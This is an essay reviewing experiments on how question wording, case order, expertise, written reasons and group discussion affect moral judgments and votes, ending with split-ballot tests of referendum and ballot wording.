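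The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect. It is a common justification for judging Push more harshly than Switch, because the person pushed is the means of stopping the vehicle, whereas the death on the sidetrack is a side effect.

In the 2012 experiment, 62% of philosophers who read Switch before Push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read Push first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman took this as a sign that philosophers were adjusting their principles to fit judgments that the order had influenced. This would be worse than an unstable answer to one dilemma, because a principle applies to many cases.

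The effect did not appear in 2015, when 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing Push or Drop first. The confidence interval for the difference, from −12 to +6 points, excludes the original 16-point difference. But the second experiment differed from the first. Half of the participants saw Drop instead of Push, half were told to reflect, and everyone read the disaster scenarios before answering the question about the doctrine. Only 66 philosophers were in conditions close to the original ones, too few to tell whether the original effect replicates.

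Some evidence suggested that the cases philosophers judged still influenced the principles they endorsed. Of those who had judged Push, 22% said that harming one person face to face to help several is better than doing so impersonally, compared with 32% of those who had judged Drop. Schwitzgebel and Cushman rightly describe their findings about principles as equivocal.

### The expertise defence

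Many philosophers use intuitions about particular cases as evidence for or against moral theories. Experiments showed that irrelevant details influence ordinary people's intuitions. Some philosophers replied with the expertise defence, the claim that their training makes their own intuitions more reliable, just as mathematicians have better intuitions about infinity than the public does.

In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini distinguishes two kinds of expertise that philosophers might have. They might have better intuitions than other people, or they might make better use of the intuitions they have, for example by discarding those that seem unreliable. Framing and order effects on single cases are evidence only against the first kind. The main experimental evidence against the second was the 2012 result about double effect, so the case against it is weaker now that this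 result has failed to replicate.

Rini also finds it puzzling that order had any effect on philosophers. Someone who settled on an answer to the trolley problem years ago could simply repeat it, and the order of the cases in a new survey should make no difference, even if some bias influenced the original answer. Rini considers four explanations:

- Some participants may not have been experts, or at least did not know these cases.
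- Some may have answered too carelessly to recognise them.
- Some may never have formed an opinion, and gave one only because the survey required it. In a separate survey that offered philosophers a range of answers about the trolley problem, only 48% simply accepted or rejected diverting the trolley.
- Some may have opinions that change from one occasion to the next.

Only the last explanation threatens the expertise defence, and in Rini's view it does so only if the philosophers whose opinions change believe those opinions are stable. The defence concerns considered judgments, the political philosopher John Rawls's term for judgments that people make confidently and under good conditions. A philosopher who knows that they keep changing their mind about a case would not count their answer as a considered judgment.

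The 2015 experiment addressed an early version of this critique. Reflection should have reduced carelessness, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked participants whether they knew the material and already had stable opinions about it. Among the philosophers, 77% knew both the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, and 40% said they had held a stable opinion about them before the experiment. Order effects were no smaller in either of these groups. Rini replied that people may dislike calling their professional opinions unstable, so their answers may not identify those with settled views. This objection is fair, and Rini's proposed study, which would question the same philosophers on two occasions and offer "no settled view" as an option, would be a better test.

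Rini notes that the earlier studies found effects in only a minority of philosophers, but a difference between groups gives the minimum share affected. For the disaster scenarios, the actual share could be from 47% to 89% of philosophers.

A second critique, published in *Synthese* like Rini's, is Horne and Livengood's *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* (2017). It distinguishes two ways order can change answers. In a genuine ordering effect, people consider all the cases before they answer, and the order still changes the answer. In an updating effect, they answer as they go, so an earlier case may have taught them something. Updating does not by itself suggest that a judgment is unreliable. Horne and Livengood add that order also affects memory and perception, so dismissing every judgment sensitive to order would leave very little to rely on.

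Schwitzgebel responded that experts are unlikely to learn much from a few familiar scenarios, and that the size and frequency of order effects matter more than their existence. He also pointed out that participants had read all the cases before they judged the doctrine of double effect, so the effect on those judgments is a genuine ordering effect by Horne and Livengood's own definition. But that effect is the one that didn't replicate. Ratings of Switch after Push could reflect updating, at least among participants who had not seen the cases before.

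The framing results avoid this objection because the comparison between 79% and 32% uses only the first disaster scenario each participant saw. Participants had not yet seen the other description, so they could not have learned anything about the disaster from it. This is the strongest result in either experiment for testing whether experts make collective verdicts more robust.

### Effects that may be smaller in experts

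Philosophers might resist some kinds of framing better than others. In *Moral intuitions*, Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) tested whether moral judgments depend on who performs an action. They used a story in which a captain is about to execute twenty villagers but will free the rest if a visitor shoots one of them. Some participants read a version in which they were the visitor, and others read one in which the visitor was a man called Jim.

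| Group | Obligatory for me | Obligatory for Jim | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 19% | 53% | −34 points |
| Philosophers | 36% | 9% | +27 points |

Both differences were statistically significant, but in opposite directions. If they were real, a panel of philosophers would be about as sensitive to point of view as a panel of students, while a mixed panel would look stable because the two effects would partly cancel. But the experiment had only 62 philosophers and 40 students, and a later study casts doubt on the effect.

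*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) reports a large experiment on how moral philosophers and laypeople responded to five kinds of framing. The experiment was preregistered, meaning that the researchers had published their plan in advance. One kind of framing, a difference in point of view, had no significant effect on either group. Another used a story about Carl, who can save five swimmers from a shark by making loud noises that will divert it towards a fisherman. Participants said how far they agreed that Carl should do this. For some, the statement ended by saying that the five swimmers would be saved, and for others that the fisherman would be killed.

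This wording significantly affected laypeople but not philosophers. Only one framing, a version of the disease problem, significantly affected philosophers on its own by the usual two-sided test. Across all five scenarios combined, framing influenced both groups. The effect was somewhat larger for laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In reply to a reader's question, one of the researchers said that the philosophers' smaller effect on the disease problem would survive a correction for testing several scenarios, but their smaller effect on the shark scenario would not. So philosophers may have some advantage over the public on the disease problem, although they still showed an effect. This result may differ from that of the 2015 experiment because the earlier study compared philosophers with other academics, who may share whatever advantage philosophers have.

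Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that nobody can tell by reasoning alone which effects philosophers will resist. Anyone who wants to appoint an expert panel would therefore need evidence about the particular kind of wording in their question.

### Writing down a justification

Asking people to explain their choices requires no special training and costs very little. The best-known evidence that it helps comes from experiments Winston Sieck and Frank Yates published in 1997. They asked some participants, before choosing, to write themselves a memo giving the best arguments for the option they planned to pick. In *A Simple Way to Make Good Decisions*, Sieck reports that the writers showed less framing bias and were more confident in their choices than people who did not write.

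The benefit may depend on how long people write. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) report in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames* that Sieck and Yates found a smaller framing effect on the disease problem only when participants had to spend 50 minutes on it. Few pollsters could ask for that much time. The added confidence may also make people who were misled by the wording harder to persuade.

Other early results were inconsistent. In a 1991 experiment by Paul Miller and Nancy Fagley, asking people for reasons seemed to remove the framing effect, but several well-established framing effects also failed to appear among people who gave no reasons. Kazuhisa Takemura found no framing effect among people who justified their choices in one experiment, but in another, 54% of them chose the gamble in the gain version and 81% in the loss version. Takemura did not count this as a framing effect because the majority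 verdict did not flip, with most people choosing the gamble in both versions. LeBoeuf and Shafir disagreed because the share choosing the gamble had still shifted by 27 points.

LeBoeuf and Shafir ran a broader test with 365 Princeton undergraduates and seven problems. Half the students had to give a brief reason for each choice. The researchers also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. All seven problems produced framing effects. In the disease problem, 28% chose the gamble in the gain version and 68% in the loss version.

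The largest effect came from a fairness question about whether poor families should receive a bigger tax allowance per child than rich families. LeBoeuf and Shafir scored "bigger" as 1, "equal" as 0 and "smaller" as −1. The average answer was 0.45 when the question described the allowance as a benefit for having more children, and −0.90 when it described the allowance as a surcharge for having fewer.

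Neither giving reasons nor enjoying thinking reliably reduced these effects. The result for any single problem is weak evidence. For the disease problem, for example, 234 people were divided between two versions and two sets of instructions, so the test could reliably detect only a reduction of more than 30 points. The similar pattern across seven problems is stronger evidence, but it doesn't rule out a small benefit.

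In a second experiment, LeBoeuf and Shafir gave each student both versions of the problems. Students who enjoyed thinking were as strongly affected as the others by the first version they saw, but they answered the two versions more consistently. LeBoeuf and Shafir suggest that careful thinkers try to be consistent when they can see that consistency applies, which they can't see from one version alone.

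This may also help explain why the reflection condition in the 2015 experiment had so little effect. Participants were told to think about other descriptions but were not given any. Longer reflection may only produce more arguments about the description they already have.

### Using experts to correct lay judgments

An organiser should not assume that an expert vote depends less on wording than a public one. In the 2015 experiment, philosophers would have recommended the safe programme by about two to one after reading the "saved" version, and the gamble by nearly four to one after reading the "die" version. If an organiser then gave the public the experts' recommendation as guidance, the wording could influence the public through both the question and the advice.

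Giving more weight to people who seem thoughtful has the same problem. Need for cognition did not predict which students could resist the first frame, and claiming to have a stable opinion did not predict which philosophers could. Confidence may be more useful. Rini cites an experiment by Jennifer Cole Wright in which ordinary people's more confident judgments were less affected by question order. An organiser could therefore ask experts how confident they are and let them abstain, but should check that the remaining answers are more stable.

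Philosophers could contribute in other ways that do not require them to be immune to framing. They are trained to notice distinctions between cases, so they could check whether two versions of a question are equivalent, write descriptions that the original author missed, or set out the main principles that would justify each option. Respondents could then answer with these descriptions and principles in front of them. The four-group design would test whether this helps. The order of the descriptions should also vary, since the first may still have more influence than the rest.

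## Testing group discussion

Thinking harder does little to reduce a framing effect when people have only one description to think about. A group can do better because someone may mention the other description. But if all the members started from the same description, they can easily spend the discussion giving each other reasons for the answer it suggested. Experiments on group discussion differ in which of these situations they set up, which explains much of the disagreement between their results.

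Most of these studies use the disease problem or something close to it, so they concern moral choices about lives and health. Others use money, logic puzzles or campaign finance law, where people may reason differently.

### Discussion compared with simply seeing the other frame

The most informative experiment is in Druckman's *Political Preference Formation* (2004). It had 580 participants and four problems, one of them the disease problem, each with a positive and a negative description of the same facts. Druckman compared four conditions:

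| Condition | What happened before people gave their final answers |
|---|---|
| Control | They read one frame |
| Opposite frame | They read one frame and then the other |
| Same-frame discussion | They read one frame and talked with people who had read the same one |
| Mixed-frame discussion | They read one frame and talked with people some of whom had read the other |

Everyone recorded a private preference at the end, so no group had to reach a decision. Druckman combined the problems into one measure, the predicted chance that a participant would make mostly "negative" choices. These are the choices people tend to make after a negative description, such as taking the gamble in the disease problem. In the control condition, this chance was 0.47 for people who read the negative frame and 0.12 for people who read the positive one. Seeing the opposite frame cut the gap from 35 points to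 7, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant.

Mixed-frame discussion also reduced framing effects and often eliminated them. Same-frame discussion was less dependable. It protected experts somewhat, but other participants remained susceptible to the frame they had read.

These results suggest that discussion helps mainly by exposing people to the frame they haven't seen. The framing effect nearly vanished in the opposite-frame condition, even though people there met nobody and heard no arguments. It remained larger after same-frame discussions, where people heard arguments but not necessarily the other description. Expertise fits this explanation too, because someone who knows the subject is more likely to work out the other description unaided.

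Conformity alone can make readers of the two frames agree in mixed groups, but it can't explain why people in the opposite-frame condition, who read both frames on their own, also gave similar answers.

The size of the benefit is less certain. If the participants were spread evenly over the eight combinations of condition and frame, each combination had about 72 people, and the 28-point gain in robustness has a margin of error of roughly 20 points. The remaining 7-point framing effect may be real, since a shift of about 10 points remained when DeKay gave people complete descriptions. Together, these results suggest that seeing both descriptions removes much of a framing effect, but perhaps not all.

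Seeing both frames could leave people halfway between the answers that each frame produces alone, without correcting anyone's mistake. That is roughly what happened to Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers in their second disaster scenario, after they had seen both wordings. In DeKay's data, by contrast, completing the descriptions barely changed the share choosing the gamble in the gain version but reduced it by nearly 13 points in the loss version, so most of the change came from people who would otherwise have read mainly about losses. Either way the verdict becomes more stable, but only correcting a mistake gives a reason to think it has also become better.

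A fair test of discussion should include a comparison group that reads both frames and answers without talking to anyone, because adding a second description to a questionnaire costs almost nothing. If discussion works better than an ordinary poll but no better than this comparison, the organisers could have done as well by adding the second description, without paying for a meeting.

Druckman's measure combines a problem about lives with problems on other subjects, so it has no separate figure for moral questions. It also covers private opinions, and a committee that has to agree on a recommendation may behave differently.

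### Groups that all start from the same frame

Experiments on group decisions have mostly given every member the same frame, and the early ones had conflicting results. In 1986, Neale, Bazerman and colleagues had people answer several scenarios alone, including a version of the disease problem, and then answer them again as a group with the same framing. *From individual preference construction to group decisions* (Milch, Weber and colleagues, 2009) reports that the framing effect was smaller for the groups. Neale and colleagues proposed that groups focus on the relevant issues and pay less attention to things like how the options are phrased.

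A later experiment suggested the opposite. In *Framing Effects and Choice Shifts in Group Decision Making*, Paese, Bieser and Tubbs (1993) gave some groups the frame their members had already seen and others the opposite frame. Milch and colleagues report that, on the disease problem, the framing effect grew in groups that saw the same frame again, at least for the gain version, and shrank in groups that saw the opposite frame. Results across the four scenarios were mixed.

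Milch and colleagues then studied 34 groups of three, drawn from student clubs and work teams in and around New York. Their moral task described an outbreak of West Nile virus expected to infect 600 Columbia University students and cause severe symptoms. One research programme would protect exactly 200 of them, and the other had a 1/3 chance of protecting everyone. The loss version described the same outcomes in terms of how many students would be infected. In 18 of the groups, members had already answered the question privately, while the other 16 groups first saw it together. All members of a group read the same version throughout.

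*Web-conferencing as a viable method for group decision research* (Handgraaf, Milch and colleagues, 2012) added 33 groups of strangers who talked by conference call. The table shows the share choosing the gamble.

| Who chose | Gain version | Loss version | Framing shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, before meeting face to face | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Face-to-face groups whose members had answered first | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
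| Face-to-face groups new to the question | 60% | 83% | 23 points |
| All groups, face to face and online | 56% | 85% | 29 points |

The difference between the frames was not statistically significant in the first 34 groups, but this did not prove that discussion had removed it. With twice as many groups, the difference was about the same size and was statistically significant.

Even the combined data give only a rough estimate of the robustness gain. Across both samples, the 105 people who answered alone first had a framing shift of about 33 points, so the gain was about 4 points, with a margin of error of around 27. Discussion could have removed most of the framing effect or made it considerably worse. The conversations were also short, averaging under five minutes face to face and about three and a half online.

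The reasons Milch and colleagues collected are more revealing than the choices. After deciding, individuals and groups wrote down their reasons, and coders who didn't know the purpose of each condition counted references to different ideas.

| Average number of references | Gain version | Loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals: illness or death | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Groups: illness or death | 0.11 | 0.56 |
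| Individuals: helping or saving | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| Groups: helping or saving | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Groups in the loss version wrote about saving people nearly as often as groups in the gain version, so in this respect discussion did bring in the other frame. But groups in the gain version hardly mentioned illness or death at all, and about one such reference appeared for every nine groups. Three people who read that 200 students would be protected could apparently discuss the matter and reach agreement without treating the 400 others as a reason for anything. (Somebody may have mentioned them aloud, since the written reasons covered only part of what a group had said.)

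Of the 12 groups that gave certainty as a reason, such as a guarantee that 200 would be protected, 9 chose the sure option, compared with 2 of the other 22. Eight of the 18 gain groups gave this reason, compared with 4 of the 16 loss groups. The frame may therefore have worked partly by making certainty sound attractive, roughly as prospect theory would predict. But the groups wrote their reasons after choosing, and some may have looked for a reason that suited the choice. The recordings give some support to the first explanation, since groups that said more in favour of the sure option during the discussion were less likely to pick the gamble.

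The frame also influenced which moral reasons people gave. Milch and colleagues call reasons such as "We would rather try to save everyone" social goals. Groups whose members had first answered privately mentioned these goals more often in the loss version (0.70 references on average, against 0.13 in the gain version). Groups new to the question mentioned them more often in the gain version (1.00 against 0.50). There were very few groups, but anyone who publishes a panel's reasons as well as its verdict should check both for framing effects.

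### A task about money

The same groups also chose between prize money at the end of the session and a larger sum three months later, a choice with no obvious moral content. In the "delay" version, they started from $65 today and considered waiting for more. In the "accelerate" version, they started from $75 in three months and considered taking less today.

Milch and colleagues measured patience with an annual discount factor. If a group regards x₁ dollars today as equal to x₂ dollars in three months, the factor is (x₁/x₂)⁴, because a year contains four such periods. A factor of 1 means that the group values money in three months as much as money today. A group with a factor of 0.94 regards $65 today as equal to about $66 in three months, and a group with a factor of 0.57 regards it as equal to about $75.

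| Who chose | Delay version | Accelerate version |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Groups whose members had answered first | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Groups new to the question | 0.94 | 0.57 |

Individuals were slightly less patient in the delay version, which is the usual direction, but the difference was not significant. Groups new to the question showed a much larger difference in the opposite direction. Because the groups' decisions depended more on the version than the individuals' did, this was a deterioration in terms of robustness gain. Anyone who checked only whether groups showed the usual bias would have called it an improvement.

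The new groups in the delay version talked for seven minutes on average, compared with about three in the other conditions, and they referred more to the needs of their own group. One very slow group could have raised the seven-minute average, and only 15 new groups provided usable answers. The two versions are also only nearly equivalent, because they offer different amounts of money. The result is a reason to test for similar reversals on moral questions, where they would matter more, but not a reason to expect them.

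### How voting can enlarge a framing effect

A group can be more sensitive to framing than its members even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose that groups of three decide by majority vote, and that each member independently favours an option with probability p. The chance that the group chooses it is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

where the first term is the chance that all three favour it and the second is the chance that exactly two do. In the original disease problem, 72% chose the sure option in the "saved" version and 22% in the "die" version. Groups of three students voting without discussion would have chosen it about 81% and 12% of the time. The framing shift would have grown from 50 points to about 68, purely because a majority vote exaggerates whichever view is already more common. The larger the groups, the stronger this effect becomes.

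This happens when the two frames put opinion on opposite sides of an even split. If 90% favour an option under one frame and 70% under the other, groups of three would choose it 97% and 78% of the time, so the shift between frames hardly changes.

This affects how we should read comparisons between groups and individuals. Individuals in the virus task chose the gamble 50% and 80% of the time. Majority voting in threes would turn these rates into 50% and 90%, a shift of 40 points, whereas the groups whose members had answered first showed a shift of 30. Discussion may therefore have helped a little, although with only 18 groups the difference could easily be chance. A better experiment would compare each group's decision with the majority vote of its members' private answers.

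An organiser who convenes many small groups can avoid the problem by counting members' private votes after discussion instead of group verdicts. Private votes can still polarise, but the counting method doesn't add to the polarisation.

### Mixed groups and different kinds of diversity

In *Group diversity and decision quality*, Yaniv (2011) compared groups whose members had all read the same frame with groups whose members had read different frames. People first chose alone between a risky and a risk-free option, then considered the same or a related problem in a group. Preferences became more extreme and the framing effect grew in the same-frame groups, while preferences converged and the framing effect fell to zero in the mixed-frame groups.

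According to persuasive-arguments theory, people move towards the side for which they hear more and better arguments, which would naturally explain the amplification. Majority voting could add to the effect.

The second result needs more caution. If a mixed group settles on one answer, its "saved" readers and its "die" readers have the same answer, so the difference between them is zero whether the group thought carefully or tossed a coin. A stricter test would vary something that affects the whole group, such as the mix of frames. Researchers could compare groups of eight "saved" readers and four "die" readers with groups of the reverse. If mixing the frames corrects the error, both kinds of group should reach similar verdicts. If the larger faction usually wins, the framing effect will reappear as a difference between the groups.

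Other kinds of diversity are a poor substitute. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) ran three large experiments on tendencies that can make foreign policy more aggressive. One was the willingness to take risks to avoid losses, which is part of the usual explanation of the disease problem. The others were reactive devaluation, which is thinking less of a proposal because an opponent made it, and the tendency to see harmful acts as intentional. Groups were about as biased as individuals, whether a leader decided or the members decided jointly, and more diverse groups were no less biased.

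This result seems to conflict with *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (2024), which found that small groups could overcome intuitive biases through dialogue and that more cognitively diverse groups deliberated more successfully. But that study used conversations about the Wason card task, a logic puzzle in which people decide which cards to turn over to test a rule. A member who finds the correct answer can show the others why it is correct. Foreign policy questions often have no answer that can be proved this way, and people of different ages or backgrounds may all react the same way to a potential loss.

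The disease problem falls somewhere in between. Although nobody can prove that the sure option is better than the gamble, anyone can prove that saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. Milch and colleagues expected this to protect groups from the effect of the frame, but it can help only if someone in the group thinks to point it out.

A simple model shows how much could depend on that. Suppose each person has a 10% chance of noticing the other description, anyone who notices mentions it, and hearing it removes the framing effect. In a group of m people, the chance that somebody notices is 1 − 0.9ᵐ, which is 27% for a group of three and 72% for twelve. A shift of 30 points among individuals would fall to about 24 in groups of three and 9 in groups of twelve. The model is optimistic because people may stay silent or fail to persuade the rest. Still, researchers can test its prediction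 that same-frame groups should become less sensitive to framing as they grow. If polarisation matters more, they should become more sensitive.

### Why the results disagree

The table compares the experiments. "Same frame" means that the group members encountered only one frame, and "both frames" means that they also learned of the other, from the researcher or from each other, before giving their final answers.

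| Experiment | Task | Final answer | Same frame | Both frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neale and colleagues | Disease problem and other scenarios | Group decision | Smaller effect | Not tested |
| Paese and colleagues | Disease problem | Group decision | Larger effect, at least in the gain version | Smaller effect |
| Druckman | Disease problem and three others | Private preference | Some protection, mainly for experts | Little or no effect left |
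| Milch and colleagues; Handgraaf and colleagues | Virus outbreak | Group decision | No clear change | Not tested |
| Yaniv | Risky choice | Preferences in the group | Larger effect | No effect left |
| Kertzer and colleagues | Foreign policy | Group decision | No clear change | Not tested |

Every experiment that included both frames found a smaller framing effect, while experiments with a single frame had mixed results. The presence of the other frame is therefore the best explanation of the overall pattern, which is unlikely to have arisen by chance in three separate studies with different procedures. But it can't explain why Neale and colleagues found a reduction with a single frame while Paese and colleagues found an increase.

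Private commitment is a weaker explanation. People who have already written down an answer may defend it in the discussion, but members answered first in both of those early experiments, and the results still differed. Milch and colleagues directly varied whether members answered before the discussion and found no significant difference on the virus task. The shift was 23 points in groups whose members had not answered first and 30 points in the others, so a modest effect is still possible.

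The distinction between moral and other tasks doesn't explain the difference in results either, since both early experiments included a version of the disease problem. That difference may well be due to chance. Experiments on groups are expensive, so they tend to have few groups, and Milch and colleagues needed a second sample to establish that groups showed a framing effect at all. A difference between two such studies doesn't support strong conclusions.

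All the moral tasks here concern public health and ask which programme to choose, not whether an act is wrong. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on a question like whether an AI system may deceive someone for their own good. The missing description may be harder to state for such a question, and group members may disagree about whether it describes the same case.

### Emphasis frames and how long they last

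The missing frame also seems to matter when two frames stress different considerations. In *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), Druckman and Nelson gave people an article about campaign finance reform in the United States, a political question with some moral content. One version emphasised the right to free speech, which counts against limits on political spending, and the other emphasised the influence of special interests, which counts in favour of limits.

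The articles moved opinion in the expected directions. The framing effect remained when people discussed the issue with others who had read the same article, but disappeared when they discussed it with people who had read the other one. The likely explanation, which is simpler than for equivalency frames, is that members of mixed groups learned about a consideration their own article had played down. An opinion based on both considerations is better informed than an opinion based on one, so this is a more convincing example of refinement than a smaller framing effect alone would be.

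When Druckman and Nelson contacted participants again about ten days later, the framing effect had gone, even among people who had not discussed the issue. This complicates any test that collects refined answers later than raw ones. Suppose an article shifts answers by 20 points on the first day, and the shift fades to 5 points within ten days on its own. An organiser who polls people on the first day and again after a ten-day programme of discussion could report a 15-point gain in robustness that is due entirely to forgetting. The comparison group therefore has to answer on the same day as the people who deliberated.

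The fading of framing effects is less reassuring for actual decisions. A referendum campaign repeats its slogans until polling day, and a survey question influences people as they answer it, so neither leaves ten days for the effect to fade.

### Deliberative Polls

Deliberative Polls seem well suited to supplying missing frames, because their organisers try to expose participants to a wide range of views. *Deliberative Distortions?* points out that deliberation does not require consensus, and participants usually fill in a private questionnaire at the end, so a Deliberative Poll is more like Druckman's experiment than a committee.

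The opinion changes can be large. America in One Room brought more than 500 registered American voters together for a long weekend in 2019 to discuss five major issues, including immigration and health care. The share of Republican participants who thought undocumented immigrants should have to return to their home countries before applying to stay permanently fell from 79% before the event to 40% afterwards. A control group answered the same questions without attending, so the event probably caused much of the change.

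This is not evidence about framing effects, because everyone answered the same wording. No Deliberative Poll appears to have randomly assigned participants to equivalent wordings and reported whether the difference in their answers shrank after discussion.

*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, describes an event for residents of New Haven, Connecticut, and the surrounding towns, in which the order of topics was randomised. Half of the participants discussed the expansion of the local airport first and then the sharing of tax revenue between towns, while the others discussed them in the reverse order. The researchers questioned people between the two sessions so that they could compare those who had already discussed an issue with those who had not. Discussion changed opinion only slightly on the airport, which people already cared about, and much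 more on revenue sharing, which they had hardly considered. The experiment isolates the effect of discussion on opinion, but not its effect on people's sensitivity to wording.

It still suggests testing discussion on unfamiliar questions, where there may be a larger framing effect to remove. Many questions about how AI systems should behave are unfamiliar. But people who know little about a subject also rely more on the briefing materials, so the wording of those materials could replace the wording of the opening question as the source of the framing effect.

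Some evidence suggests that Deliberative Polls avoid the amplification that Yaniv found in same-frame groups. *Deliberative Distortions?* examined 21 of these events, with 2,601 pairings of a discussion group and an issue, and found no routine or strong tendency for groups to become more extreme or more uniform. Balanced materials, trained moderators and random assignment to groups may all contribute. However, these figures describe how opinion moved within each group. A briefing that describes a policy in one-sided terms can sway every group without making any of them unusually extreme.

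Testing this would add little to the cost of an event. The organisers could randomly divide both the participants and a control group between two equivalent wordings of each question. With 250 people per wording in each group, the robustness gain on a single question would have a margin of error of about 12 points, and somewhat more after allowing for similarity within discussion groups. That is too imprecise to detect a small gain, but Deliberative Polls often ask dozens of questions, and the average gain across them could be estimated considerably more precisely. The organisers would also need a third group, who read both wordings at home and answered without attending, to learn whether the discussion contributed anything beyond supplying the missing frame.

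## Testing the wording of ballots and of the questions put to assemblies

People who have thought hard about an issue and discussed it with others still have to express their opinion by answering a question that somebody else wrote. In a referendum, the question is a sentence or two on a ballot, often drafted by officials or politicians with a stake in the result. In a citizens' assembly, it is the remit, which sets the assembly's task. Careful deliberation does little good if the ballot misleads people about what they are voting for or the remit leaves out the options they would have preferred.

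Ballots are well suited to a perturbation test because two summaries of the same measure would bring the same law into force, so a voter who understood the law should vote the same way under both. This holds even if the summaries are emphasis frames, which can justify different answers in an ordinary survey. A voter can reasonably change their vote after learning something from a fuller summary, but the shorter summary would have led them to cast a vote they didn't intend, so the framing shift shows a fault in the ballot.

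### How a split-ballot test works

A split-ballot test gives different wordings of a ballot question to random parts of a sample. A thorough version has five steps:

1. Collect rival wordings, such as the official text, the text each campaign would prefer and a plain-language version. A lawyer should confirm that all of them describe the same legal change.
2. Show each respondent one version, chosen at random.
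3. Ask how they would vote, and let them leave the question blank, as they could on a real ballot.
4. Ask what would change if the measure passed. Then describe the policy fully and ask for their opinion of it, to find out how many people voted against their own view. These questions must come after the vote, because the explanation could undo the effect of the wording.
5. Compare the versions on support, blank votes and comprehension.

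In *Ballot Initiatives*, Yost describes a simpler test that the Franklin & Marshall College Poll ran in September 2016. Pennsylvania was about to vote on raising the retirement age for judges from 70 to 75. The November ballot text gave the new age but not the current one, so a reader could easily think the measure introduced a limit on how long judges may serve.

| Version | Would vote yes |
|---|---|
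| November ballot, without the current retirement age | 64% |
| Earlier text, written for the May primary | 45% |
| Pollsters' plain-language version | 37% |

The measure passed by 51% to 49%, although 64% had said yes in the poll. Yost plausibly suggests that the vote was closer because news coverage of a court case about the wording had taught voters what the measure would do. Undecided voters can't explain the drop, since the 64% had already said yes, but the people who voted may have differed from those polled.

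### Naming the current law

*Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording* reports a smaller effect of the same kind. Naming the current law in a ballot question moved approval by 5 to 8 points, and the least informed people moved most. This makes sense, because a reminder of the law adds nothing for people who already know it.

Its example is California's Proposition 8 of 2008, which defined marriage as between a man and a woman. Supporters had collected signatures under a title about limiting marriage. The state's supreme court then legalised same-sex marriage, and the attorney general retitled the measure to state that it would eliminate the right of same-sex couples to marry. The clause was the same under both titles, but only the new title reflected the change in the law.

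Proposition 8 passed with about 52% of the vote, so a loss of 3 points would have defeated it. But it passed under the title that named the existing right. If naming that right reduced support, the proposition would have passed by a wider margin under the old title.

### Whether information protects voters

In the summer of 2010, political scientists tested whether campaign information reduces the effect of ballot wording. They surveyed 6,101 Americans about two measures, one based on Proposition 8 and the other on public funding of abortion. Each person read one of two descriptions of each measure, chosen at random. A random part of the sample also saw which prominent interest groups had endorsed each side, which made this a four-group design with endorsements as the refinement.

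The wording could change the outcome of an election, even on these contentious questions. Endorsements greatly reduced its effect. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,500 people, and the margin of error for the robustness gain on a single measure was about 5 points. The experiment could therefore detect whether a large framing effect had nearly disappeared, but not whether a small one had shrunk modestly.

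Endorsements probably work because they tell voters what a measure does. Someone who learns that a civil liberties group opposes a marriage amendment can guess that the amendment takes away a right, whatever its title suggests. This takes very little thought, so endorsements can make a verdict more robust to wording without making it more reflective. Whether they also make it better depends on voters following groups that share their values and have read the measure correctly.

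The endorsements in the experiment appeared with the question, whereas real voters often have to find and remember such information. In a smaller survey in 2012, only 6% of respondents clicked on a clearly visible link to the measure's full text just below the summary. The Center for Civic Design's *What we know about writing ballot questions that give voters confidence* lists what voters found helpful in a guide: an impartial summary, statements from both sides, a short list of groups for and against, and links to the full text. The list of groups will probably protect voters from a slanted summary better than the links will.

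Familiarity with an issue may not protect voters from being swayed by wording. *Ballot Titles and Voter Decision Making on Ballot Questions* (Hastings and Cann, 2014) found strong framing effects on a hotly contested, fairly simple measure that voters understood relatively well. The ballot title mainly influenced whether previous supporters of the measure abstained. Such abstentions could change the result even if no one switched sides.

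| | Yes | No | Blank | Yes, as a share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title A | 45% | 40% | 15% | 53% |
| Title B | 37% | 40% | 23% | 48% |

A survey that made everyone choose yes or no could miss this effect. The legal threshold also matters, because a constitutional amendment in Minnesota needs a majority of everyone who votes in the election. A blank therefore counts as a no, and this measure would fail under either title.

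Difficult language may also lead people to abstain. *Yes, No, or No Idea?*, from the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, describes a study of 40 measures from statewide elections, none with an obvious partisan or moral theme. People were more likely to support measures written in familiar words, and to oppose or skip those they found hard to read. Support in the study closely matched the election results. But the 40 measures differed in content as well as language, and popular proposals may be easier to describe. A split-ballot test avoids this problem because it changes the wording while keeping the proposal the same.

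### When an opinion doesn't become the matching vote

People can have a clear opinion on an issue without knowing which answer on the ballot expresses it. A "yes" on Missouri's Proposition A in November 2026 was a vote to keep a congressional map that the state legislature had passed and that would probably give Republicans another seat. Saint Louis University's *SLU/YouGov Poll* (2026) asked 305 people about the map twice. In February they read a full explanation of what the legislature had done, and in August they read the ballot wording.

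| Opinion of the map in February | Yes in August | No in August | Not sure in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported it | 48% | 19% | 33% |
| Opposed it | 20% | 53% | 27% |

Only about half gave the answer that matched their earlier opinion, and the number who were unsure rose from 33 to 101. Some people may have changed their minds in six months, and the poll had no control group that read the same wording twice. But supporters and opponents of the map switched at almost the same rate, which looks more like confusion or noise. If opinion had turned against the map, supporters should have switched more often than opponents.

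This kind of confusion doesn't favour either side, but it can hide a clear public view. Suppose 60% of voters opposed the map and 40% supported it. At the rates in the table, 31% would answer yes and 39% no. Among those who gave an answer, the opponents' lead would shrink from 20 points to about 12. If their initial lead had been smaller, chance or a slight slant in the wording could decide the result.

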